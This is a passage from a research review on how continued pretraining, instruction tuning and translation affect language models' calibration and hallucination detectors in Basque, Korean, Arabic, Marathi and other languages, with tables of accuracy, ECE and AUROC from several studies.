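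The choice of training text affects how far the model moves. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained models on about 4.5 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or in a mix that was 20% English. They then measured three things:

- Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text in the new language better.
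- Accuracy on exam, trivia and similar questions in that language.
- In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Their test, Copain, gives lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and checks whether the model works out that it should name the largest number.

| Model | Basque perplexity | Basque questions | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 23.6 | 27% | 45% |
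| Trained with English | 3.4 | 34% | 43% |
| Trained without English | 3.6 | 29% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 2.3 | 42% | 52% |
| Trained with English | 1.5 | 49% | 50% |
| Trained without English | 1.5 | 46% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 2.2 | 42% | 41% |
| Trained with English | 1.7 | 56% | 42% |
| Trained without English | 1.8 | 55% | 41% |

The two versions of Llama 2 7B predicted Basque text about equally well, but the one trained without English had lost more than half its score on Copain. Checking only perplexity would have missed this loss. The score fell to nearly zero in the first few training steps and then recovered slowly. After 100 steps, the weights of the version trained without English had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those of the version trained with English, and after 1,000 steps they had moved fifteen times as far.

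When Llama 2 was trained on Basque, including English in only the first tenth of the training steps worked about as well as including it throughout. Averaging the weights over the course of training was also effective. However, English did not always prevent the damage, as Llama 2 7B's Copain score still fell from 45% to 33% after Arabic training that included English. Llama 3.1 8B, which handled Basque much better to begin with, lost almost nothing even without English.

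During Basque training, Elhady and colleagues also tracked the perplexity of right and wrong answer labels on multiple-choice questions. When the training data included English, the wrong labels became less likely while the right ones stayed about as likely. Without English, both became much less likely at first, and the gap between them remained smaller than with English. This is close to a test of token probabilities as a warning signal, but it compares right and wrong options averaged over all questions, so it does not show whether the model was less confident on the questions it got wrong.

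These experiments did not test any hallucination detectors, so the effect of the training on the signals has to be inferred. Signals that depend on the model following a prompt are probably the most at risk: stated percentages, hedges that the developer requests by giving examples, and the probabilities of answer letters. A model that can no longer learn the format from examples in its prompt could score badly on all three, even on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. A probe trained on the original model would also be at risk, because large changes in the weights are likely to shift the hidden states it reads. Agreement between samples depends less on the prompt, though answers in inconsistent formats could look like disagreement. A probe retrained on the new model is the most likely to work.

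These risks are probably smaller for regional models whose continued pretraining data includes English, such as SEA-LION v3. Developers include English to avoid the kind of drop in performance seen with Latxa. After continued pretraining without English, a preliminary 7B version scored 24% on a four-option reading test, which is about chance level and 13 points below the version trained with English.

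### Old probes on updated models

Two studies applied probes trained on an original model to an updated version, though neither update taught the model a new language and the probes were trained to detect properties other than correct answers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to recognise harmful requests, private information and similar content. After light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the AUROC of the old probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests. Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present in a different form. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the hidden states without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. This method is loosely similar to the mean shifting that Xiao and colleagues used for Khmer.

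In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes that recognised harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions and to reasoning models made by further training. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by less than 0.03 on the main test. This is partly because a fixed probe still picks up a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, which is 82% at 35 degrees.

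The studies disagree less than they seem to, because how well an old probe survives seems to depend a lot on what it detects. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that use similar wording. Probes trained on XSTest were also the most stable in Duan's experiments, with a large drop in only 8% of tests across all types of update, compared with 57% for private information. The entity features of Ferrando and colleagues survived chat training, but this is little evidence of whether a probe for correct answers would still work in a model that has since learned Basque.

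### Confidence after instruction tuning

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how instruction tuning affects models' confidence. They tuned the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three instruction datasets in high-resource languages. They then gave the models the same exam questions in 42 languages from Global-MMLU and 29 from MMLU-ProX, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

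The table shows Gemma's results on Global-MMLU after tuning on OpenHermes, one of the three datasets. The last column gives the results with label smoothing, which changes the training target.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46% → 53% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| German | 37% → 44% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Arabic | 33% → 38% | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
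| Bengali | 30% → 33% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Amharic | 27% → 28% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

After tuning, accuracy in Amharic rose by about one point while calibration error more than doubled. In Yoruba, which does not appear in the tuning data, confidence also rose with almost no change in accuracy. Huang and colleagues emphasise this overconfidence in languages with little text, but Gemma's calibration also became much worse in English. Tuning made the model overconfident in nearly every language, though English showed a clearer gain in accuracy.

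The effect of instruction tuning on calibration depended on the model and the data. Tuning on OpenHermes raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) across the 42 languages from 0.05 to 0.32 in Gemma, from 0.02 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.04 to 0.05 in Mistral. On MMLU-ProX, whose questions have up to ten options, the same tuning slightly improved Mistral's calibration, lowering its ECE from 0.15 to 0.13.

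Label smoothing tackles overconfidence during training. Normally, the training target gives a probability of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to everything else. Smoothing takes a small share β of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K possibilities. The target q for each possibility k, and the loss that training minimises, are then

$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

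Here y is the correct answer, the term in bold is 1 when k is that answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's probability. With four options and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the correct option approaches 1, so training always rewards more confidence. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at 0.925 and rises above that. A language model's options are all the tokens in its vocabulary, so each wrong token gets only a tiny share.

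Smoothing lowered average ECE for every combination of model and dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy, and needed no extra data in the other languages. With OpenHermes, it brought Gemma's average ECE back from 0.32 to 0.04. It was less reliable in individual languages, and when Mistral was tuned on another dataset, Alpaca, smoothing raised its ECE in Amharic from 0.14 to 0.20. Only those who tune the model can use the method.

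Huang and colleagues do not report AUROC, so tuning may have inflated confidence without changing how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* that tuning can improve this ranking. They tuned three small chat models on English question sets, which raised accuracy by at most about six points. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.81 to between 0.85 and 0.87 for semantic entropy, and from 0.82 to between 0.87 and 0.89 for whole-answer probability. Results for probes were mixed.

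The tuned models gave answers of more uniform length, and the detectors that compare samples did better where length varied less, so the better scores do not necessarily mean that the models had become better at recognizing their own errors. Tuning on a consistent answer style might also help these detectors in Basque or Lao, but Hu and colleagues tested only English.

### The missing before-and-after test

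A literature search found no study that measured a probe for correct answers, an internal feature or a calibration score just before and after continued pretraining on a new language. The closest was Brzezinka's comparison of the instruction-tuned PLLuM models with the models they started from, but it measured whether a name was familiar, not whether an answer was right.

A direct test is already possible because Llama 2, Latxa and BertaQA are publicly available. Latxa is a base model, so instruction tuning would not confound the comparison. A researcher could have both models answer the questions in English and Basque, then sort the questions into those only Llama 2 got right, those only Latxa got right, and those where the two had the same result. The researcher could then test two probes on Latxa's answers, one trained on Llama 2's answers and one trained on Latxa's. If only the Latxa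 probe worked, the signal would still exist in Latxa but in a different form. If the Llama 2 probe failed mainly on facts that Latxa had gained or lost, it would have learned which facts Llama 2 had stored rather than a general signal that a model has stored the relevant fact.

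## Evidence from Korean and Arabic models

Several studies have compared finished regional models with general-purpose ones on the same questions. They show how often regional models are wrong about local subjects, and whether the models' confidence or internal states reveal the errors. They cannot isolate the effect of continued pretraining, because the models differ in many other ways. The most detailed results are for Korean and Arabic.

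### Korean questions about Korea

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models on 938 short questions about Korea, such as which Korean university was first to connect to the internet. Workers on two Korean crowdsourcing platforms wrote 1,501 questions and checked those from the other platform. Researchers then checked them too, and the two rounds of checks removed more than a third. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Naver's HCX-005, got wrong. Nine of the 21 models tested come from Korean companies. Some of the researchers work for Naver, which makes the HCX SEED models in the test.

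GPT-4o graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counted as not attempted, but a refusal with an invented excuse, such as a claim that no clear records exist, counted as incorrect. On answers from one HCX model, this stricter rule raised the grader's agreement with human experts from 75% to 98%. In a separate prompt, the models answered again and rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

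The table below shows nine of the models. ECE is in percentage points, so 61.5 equals 0.615 on the usual scale. It covers only the questions a model attempted. The last column is a new calculation, not a figure from the paper.

| Model | Origin | Correct | Declined | Wrong | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | Korean | 31.6% | 6.1% | 62.3% | 61.5 | 95% |
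| Gemma 3-27B | Multilingual | 28.3% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 70.0 | 98% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B | Korean | 27.7% | 1.2% | 71.0% | 64.1 | 92% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | Korean | 17.2% | 1.2% | 81.6% | 68.4 | 86% |
| Gemma 3-12B | Multilingual | 17.2% | 0.1% | 82.7% | 80.8 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Multilingual | 15.6% | 0.2% | 84.1% | 71.4 | 87% |
| Qwen 3-32B | Multilingual | 10.5% | 1.0% | 88.5% | 81.9 | 93% |
| VARCO-8B | Korean | 5.3% | 4.8% | 89.9% | 86.7 | 92% |
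| Llama 3.1-8B | Multilingual | 5.3% | 2.1% | 92.6% | 83.1 | 89% |

On KoSimpleQA, a test about Korea modeled on the English SimpleQA, HCX SEED-14B answered twice as many questions correctly as Llama 3.1-70B, a model five times its size. On SimpleQA itself, Llama answered 12.9% correctly and HCX only 2.4%. HCX still gave twice as many wrong answers as correct ones on KoSimpleQA, and it rarely declined to answer.

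Ko and colleagues point out that HCX and Kanana have much lower calibration error than Llama 3.1-70B, but this does not make them better at judging their own answers. For a model that is overconfident throughout, ECE plus accuracy on attempted questions gives average confidence, as in the earlier calculation for Llama's maths answers. The sum is about 95% for HCX (33.6 + 61.5) and about 87% for Llama (15.7 + 71.4). HCX was therefore more confident than Llama, and its calibration error was lower only because it answered more of the attempted questions correctly. The sums are approximate because accuracy and confidence come from different prompts. They would also be too high for any model that was underconfident in some bins.

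A fairer comparison pairs models that are right equally often. Kanana-8B's ECE was six points lower than Gemma 3-27B's, and EXAONE-32B's was twelve points lower than Gemma 3-12B's, but VARCO-8B's was slightly higher than Llama 3.1-8B's. Both results that favour the Korean models involve Gemma, whose three larger versions all have an implied confidence of 98% or 99%. These results may therefore reflect a quirk of Gemma more than any benefit of Korean training.

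The paper does not report AUROC, so it is unknown whether HCX is at least more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

### The same questions in English

Ko and colleagues also translated the questions into English, which changes the language while keeping the subject matter and the model the same.

| Model | Correct, Korean → English | Declined, Korean → English | Accuracy on attempted questions |
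|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6% → 8.5% | 6.1% → 44.9% | 33.6% → 15.4% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B | 27.7% → 10.6% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 28.1% → 10.9% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | 17.2% → 14.9% | 1.2% → 1.7% | 17.4% → 15.1% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 28.3% → 27.6% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 28.3% → 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 15.6% → 27.2% | 0.2% → 40.5% | 15.7% → 46.0% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.5% → 14.5% | 1.0% → 1.6% | 10.6% → 14.8% |

On KoSimpleQA, Llama 3.1-70B answered more questions about Korea correctly in English than in Korean, even though it declined 40% of the English ones. It answered 84% of all questions wrong in Korean and 32% in English. Aggarwal and colleagues found the opposite, an advantage for a country's own language, though naming a country that fits the language helps less on KoSimpleQA. Llama was also better calibrated in English, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 29.8, compared with 71.4 in Korean.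 Its implied confidence was about 11 points lower in English, while its accuracy on attempted questions was 30 points higher.

How often Llama declines to answer therefore seems to depend heavily on the language of the question. A developer who tested it in English would often see it decline questions about Korea, but users asking in Korean would almost never see it do so.

This tendency to decline questions may not carry over to a regional model either. NCSoft built VARCO-8B from a Llama model, as its full name, Llama-VARCO, indicates. On the English questions, Llama 3.1-8B declined 70% and got 24% wrong, while VARCO declined 6% and got 85% wrong. Either NCSoft's further training removed the tendency, or the company started from a base version of Llama that never had it.

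HCX declined nearly half of the English questions, but it seems to have chosen them badly. With its reasoning mode on, in which it writes out its thinking before answering, it declined only 0.6% of the English questions, and the share it got right rose from 8.5% to 15.3%. Ko and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning brings out knowledge the model already has. But accuracy on the questions it attempted was 15.4% in both modes, so the gain came from attempting more questions. If HCX had been declining the questions it was least likely to answer correctly, that accuracy should have fallen once it attempted nearly all of them, unless reasoning made up the difference.

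In Korean, reasoning raised HCX's accuracy only from 31.6% to 34.0%. It also lowered the model's implied confidence from 95% to 90%, which accounts for most of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) from 61.5 to 55.8. Reasoning also made Qwen 3-32B less confident, but it made EXAONE-32B more confident and slightly less accurate, and EXAONE-32B's ECE rose by nine points.

Reasoning helps only if the model holds the relevant facts. One question asks which of Korea's "first-generation new towns", a group of five planned cities, has low density and many houses with gardens. HCX answered Sanbon without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the five towns and correctly chose Ilsan. Qwen 3-32B, also with reasoning, answered Hannam New Town, which does not exist.

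### Arabic models on Arab culture

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 models, including four Arabic ones (ALLaM, Fanar, Jais and Noon), on 827 Arabic questions, many of them designed to mislead. People compared every answer with a verified reference and marked it as a hallucination if it stated something false as fact. Admissions of ignorance and cautious answers did not count as hallucinations.

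Of the 827 questions, 308 are about Arab culture. The paper gives each model's rate of factual hallucination on those 308 and on the whole set, which is enough to calculate the rate on the other 519.

| Model | Arab culture | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45% | 26% |
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic) | 69% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 50% |
| Jais 6.7B (Arabic) | 76% | 83% |
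| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 57% |
| Fanar 9B (Arabic) | 84% | 76% |
| Noon 7B (Arabic) | 89% | 83% |

ALLaM hallucinated less about Arab culture than Qwen3 235B, which has more than thirty times as many parameters, but did much worse on everything else. Jais was the only one of the nine models to do better on cultural questions than on the rest. As in Korean, training on local text partly made up for small size. But the Arabic models did not outperform GPT-5 or Claude, and Fanar and Noon did badly on cultural and other questions alike.

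Even ALLaM, an Arabic model, badly misinterpreted a proverb that tells the listener to redden their eyes, puff out their cheeks and hold back their hands. The proverb means that one should suppress anger and not rush to punish, but ALLaM's answer was that someone had helped or served the speaker.

If a detector learned from Qwen3 235B to treat answers about Arab culture as less reliable, that rule would not help on ALLaM, for which the topic makes almost no difference.

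The hallucination rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. Alansari and Luqman ran the same 17 models on a larger set of questions and kept the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They wrote the other 500 to target the weaknesses this revealed. They did not measure calibration, so a model could also have a low rate because it hedges more.

### A detector moved between English and Arabic

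*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), another study from the same group, examines whether internal signals reveal such errors. It tested two Arabic models, ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B, and four general ones. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed ALLaM for Arabic and English. SILMA is an Arabic adaptation of Gemma 2 9B.

Their detector extends an English method called HalluShift. An ordinary probe reads the content of a hidden state, but HalluShift measures how much the state changes as it moves through the model. It uses three groups of features:

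- Hidden states. The method takes every second layer and compares each one with the next. Cosine similarity shows whether the two vectors point the same way, and Wasserstein distance shows how far their values have shifted. It averages both over all the tokens in the answer.
- Attention. It makes the same two comparisons between layers for the weights that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.
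- Token probabilities. It records the highest and lowest probability in the model's vocabulary at each step, then summarises them, for example by counting the steps at which even the most likely token had a probability below 0.1.

A small neural network learns to identify hallucinated answers from these features. Because the features do not encode particular words, they might transfer between languages better than the final-layer states that Datta and colleagues used.

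The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of English questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o translated the questions into Arabic, and the team corrected the translations by hand. This left 772 questions in both languages, of which 193 were used for testing. Each model answered in both languages, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, agreeing with a human annotator on 91% of a sample. The table gives the detector's AUROC, averaged over six training runs.

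| Model | English only | Arabic only | Trained on English, tested on Arabic | Trained on Arabic, tested on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA 9B (Arabic) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

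For both Arabic models, the detector worked when it was trained and tested in the same language, but one trained on English failed on their Arabic answers. On Phi-4-mini's Arabic answers, the English-trained detector did as well as one trained on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that training multilingual models on large, balanced collections of text aligns their languages internally, whereas heavy training on Arabic leaves a model's Arabic less well aligned with its English.

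If they are right, adapting a model to a region could make English detectors less useful for it. But the evidence is weak because it covers only two models and includes no results for Gemma 2 9B, the model SILMA is based on. Without those results, we can't tell whether SILMA's developers introduced the problem or inherited it from Gemma.

ALLaM's poor result may have little to do with language. Its detector also transferred badly between two sets of Arabic questions, scoring 0.55 from TruthfulQA to HalluScore and 0.44 in the other direction. From Arabic to English, ALLaM and Aya both scored 0.57, although Aya is multilingual and should have scored higher under that explanation.

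For SILMA, the trouble lies in one group of features. The team repeated the experiment with each group alone and in combination:

| Features used for SILMA | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.44 |

With the hidden-state features removed, a detector trained on English scored 0.75 on Arabic, not far below the 0.79 of one trained on Arabic. SILMA therefore has signals that work in both languages. An AUROC of 0.32 is well below chance, so in SILMA the layer-to-layer changes that accompany errors in English seem to accompany correct answers in Arabic. Datta and colleagues had imagined such a reversal, but their probes mostly scored slightly above chance. A developer could not have known in advance to drop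 these features, because they were among the most useful for most of the other models, but a small set of labelled Arabic answers would have revealed the problem.

Sampling error could explain many of the smaller differences. With 193 test answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is between four and five points, so neither of SILMA's full-detector scores is clearly below chance. The HalluScore results are even less certain. The published scores imply that only 9 of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers and 12 of Aya's were free of hallucination, so a few answers could change the AUROC considerably.

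The team also processed the features differently in the cross-language tests. Within a language, they scaled the features in the usual way, using the training answers. Across languages, they reshaped each language's features separately to follow the same bell curve, because token probabilities tend to be lower in Arabic. This probably helped the detector transfer, but it means the drop from one column to another does not measure the effect of language alone.

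### What Jais's confidence is worth

Researchers have tested the calibration of Jais, a family of Arabic and English models from 2023, at least twice. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Koto and colleagues tested Jais and two other models on ArabicMMLU, a set of Arabic school exam questions. Across 40 tasks, average confidence and accuracy had a correlation above 0.9.

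The strong correlation between Jais's average confidence and average accuracy across subjects does not establish that the model is well calibrated. If a model's confidence were exactly 30 points too high in every subject, the correlation would still be 1. Confidence could also follow the difficulty of each subject perfectly without indicating which answers within a subject were wrong. The multilingual model BLOOMZ had an equally strong correlation, so this was not a particular strength of Jais.

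Mariya's November 2026 study examines individual answers to 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. It compares Jais-adapted-7B-chat, which is built on Llama 2, with Qwen 2.5 7B, and measures confidence as the probability of the chosen option.

| Measure | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 92% | 61% | 62% |
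| ECE | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Jais had a lower calibration error (ECE) than Qwen in both languages, but its confidence was less useful. Its ECE was lower because its confidence was lower, whereas HCX had a lower ECE than Llama because it was more accurate. After temperature scaling, nearly all of Jais's confidence values in Arabic were close to its overall accuracy of 31%, which gives a low ECE but is little help in judging whether any single answer is correct. When Jais answered only the 20% of Arabic questions on which it was most confident, 54% of its answers were still wrong, compared with 35% for Qwen.

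Another test in the paper, conformal prediction, shows the same weakness. It replaces a single answer with a set of options just large enough to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. For a confident, accurate model, the set would usually contain one or two options. For Jais in Arabic, the sets contained 89% of the options on average, while randomly chosen sets would need 90% of the options to include the right answer equally often.

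Most of this weakness probably comes from Jais's lack of medical knowledge. Random guessing would get 24% of the Arabic questions right, and Jais did only seven points better. As with the Bengali exam questions, lucky guesses limit the achievable AUROC, here to about 0.65 for Jais in Arabic and 0.79 for Qwen. Each model's AUROC was roughly halfway between chance and its limit, so on this rough estimate Jais was no worse than Qwen at distinguishing informed answers from guesses.

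Jais also chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, although C was the right answer for only 24%. It often answered with an Arabic letter, so Mariya had added together the probabilities of the Arabic and Latin versions of each letter. Counting only Latin letters cut the share of C answers to 29% but left accuracy, ECE and AUROC almost unchanged.

The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so the study cannot show that either model is worse calibrated because of the language. It also did not test Llama 2, which would have shown what the Arabic adaptation changed.

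### Southeast Asian and Indian models

A literature search found no calibration study of a Southeast Asian regional model, but accuracy figures give some indication of how well a detector built for an original model might work on its regional version. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of SeaLLM 3 got 59.1% of local exam questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese right, compared with 57.8% for Qwen 2 7B. Nguyen and colleagues say SeaLLM 3's developers started from this kind of model. SeaLLM's lead was slightly larger, at 1.9 points, on a regional version of the general exam set MMLU.

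By the reasoning used earlier for Basque, a detector that perfectly predicted which questions Qwen 2 gets right would reject at least one in 45 of SeaLLM's correct answers on the local exams. The minimum for the Basque version of Llama was one in five. The true rate for SeaLLM could be much higher if the model gained many facts and lost nearly as many.

Other regional models have changed more. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports broad gains in cultural and other knowledge for its 120-billion-parameter model over the Nemotron model it started from, but does not claim the same for its 30-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model received less than a quarter as much added text. This fits the Basque results, in which larger models gained more from the same training. It also suggests that a detector built for the larger Nemotron model would need more careful retesting than one built for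 the smaller model.

Two regional models from India scored very differently on *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a hallucination test in several Indian languages. With prompts in those languages, Krutrim 2 had a main score of 0.29 (higher is better), compared with 0.11 for Mistral NeMo, whose architecture it uses, and 0.37 for Gemma 3 27B. Navarasa 2.0, the other Indian model, scored 0.06, below even the smallest Gemma 3, which has 270 million parameters.

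## Translated tests, local questions and grading errors

Most of the evidence so far comes from translated English questions, and in many studies a program or another language model graded the answers. Either choice can change a study's conclusion.

### Translated and local questions in Marathi

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared translated and local questions in Marathi, a language of western India. The study tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three steps:

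1. The model reads a question and, without trying to solve it, states its chance of getting it right as a percentage.
2. It answers the question, writing out its reasoning.
3. It reads the question and its own answer, then states the chance that the answer is right.

Kale first ran this in English on 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles. Google Translate then put them all into Marathi, and two native speakers checked samples of the translations. The local set has 201 questions that three native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. One asks where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022.

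Besides ECE and AUROC, Kale reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The table gives the English results, first for the estimate made before answering and then for the one made afterwards.

| Model and test | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
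|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.209 → 0.203 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.366 → 0.330 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.469 → 0.313 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.119 → 0.114 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude, maths | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.231 → 0.140 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.316 → 0.456 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

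Translation into Marathi changed ECE on maths and logic by at most 0.04. The next table compares trivia with the local questions. Kale reports no AUROC for the translated questions and no Brier score for either Marathi set.

| Model and time of estimate | ECE, English trivia | ECE, translated trivia | ECE, local questions | AUROC, English trivia | AUROC, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
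| GPT-5.4, before | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
| GPT-5.4, after | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
| Claude, before | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.656 | 0.558 |
| Claude, after | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

GPT-5.4 was about as well calibrated on translated trivia as on the English originals, and Claude was somewhat worse. Both were much more poorly calibrated on the local questions. A researcher who tested only the translations would have concluded that stated confidence works about as well in Marathi as in English.

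But the local questions may have been harder, which alone would raise ECE, and Kale does not report accuracy on this set. GPT-5.4's calibration errors on local questions are also close to its errors on English maths and logic, so errors of this size can occur without Marathi or local news.

GPT-5.4 ranked its answers much better in maths and logic than on local questions, but its ranking was already poor on English trivia. With 201 answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is at least 0.04, so chance could explain the further drop on local questions. Claude's drops of 0.10 and 0.09 are more likely to be real.

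Asking for confidence after the answer rather than before it cut ECE on local questions by about a third in both models, but made almost no difference on trivia. The answers were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the stated confidence. This is inconvenient for developers who want the model to decide whether to look something up before it answers, because only the less reliable estimate is available at that point.

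The two sets differ in other ways too. The trivia questions have been public since 2017, so the models may have seen them with their answers. A matching program graded answers to the translated questions, while native speakers graded answers to the local ones and could give partial credit. One local question asks which city the politician Bacchu Kadu was touring in 2023. The reference answer is Solapur, but he may well have toured other cities that year. Kale acknowledges that the gap cannot be attributed to locality alone. Asking the same 201 questions in English, as the KoSimpleQA team did with its Korean questions, would separate the effect of language from that of subject matter.

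Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers from across the tests by type of error. Answers with made-up facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after. This is partly because of how the categories were defined, since the annotators counted only confident fabrications as made-up facts and put hedged answers in another group.

### TruthfulQA in four more languages

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA's 817 questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They tested six chat models and the six base models behind them. They trained a Gemma 2 model to grade the answers, and also computed a multiple-choice score, which is the share of probability that a model gives to true reference answers rather than false ones.

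| Models and measure | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, grader | 76.5% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 67.1% | 55.1% |
| Chat models, multiple choice | 57.7% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 58.2% | 51.7% |
| Base models, grader | 46.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 42.1% |

Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the gaps between languages are smaller than they expected. This is truer of the best model, Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 84% in English to 73% in Basque, than of Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 71% to 41%. The gaps also depend on the measure. Chat models score slightly higher in Galician than in English on the multiple-choice measure, but nine points lower when scored by the grader. The grader agreed with human judgements more closely than the multiple-choice measure did in all five languages.

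The base models score higher for truthfulness in Spanish than in English only because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. The base version of Llama 3 70B gave informative answers to 96% of the English questions and 75% of the Spanish ones. Its truthfulness scores were 44% in English and 59% in Spanish.

Earlier researchers had classed 288 of the TruthfulQA questions as universal, such as why chameleons change colour, and the other 529 as dependent on place or time, such as what US law forbids people to do to a flag. Every chat model did better on the universal questions, and some scored close to 90%. A test made only of universal questions would therefore make models look more reliable than they are. But the context-dependent questions are mostly about the United States, so the result is not evidence about the Basque local knowledge that BertaQA tests.

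The team repeated the test with translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find out whether professional translation was necessary. The chat models' average scores changed by one point or less in every language, but about 100 of the 817 verdicts changed in each comparison, often because a synonym in the question led the model to a different answer. These changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the average. But a hallucination detector has to classify individual answers correctly, so its labels have to come from the exact wording used to test it.

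### Translation and spelling errors in mTREx

The estimate that about 90% of mTREx's translations are correct comes from 50 question-answer pairs that Datta and colleagues checked for each language and question type. The share ranged from 80% for Hindi questions about official languages to 96% for Urdu questions about capitals. Most of the errors were variant spellings of names. When they were choosing a translation system, some systems translated the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A model that answers such a question wrongly may still have learned about the company.

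A program graded the models' answers, counting an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. A person also graded 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers for each language and question type. The table shows how often the two grades matched.

| Questions | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 90% | 80% | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Country | 96% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
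| Official language | 100% | 94% | 92% | 78% | 96% |

Results for capitals were weaker than the averages, which were over 95% in English and over 88% in the other languages. When the program made errors in English, it tended to accept wrong answers. For example, when asked for the capital of Houghton County, the model named Hancock, and the program accepted this because the reply also contained the word "Houghton". In the other languages, its errors were mostly rejections of right answers, such as Kingstown in a slightly different Bengali spelling.

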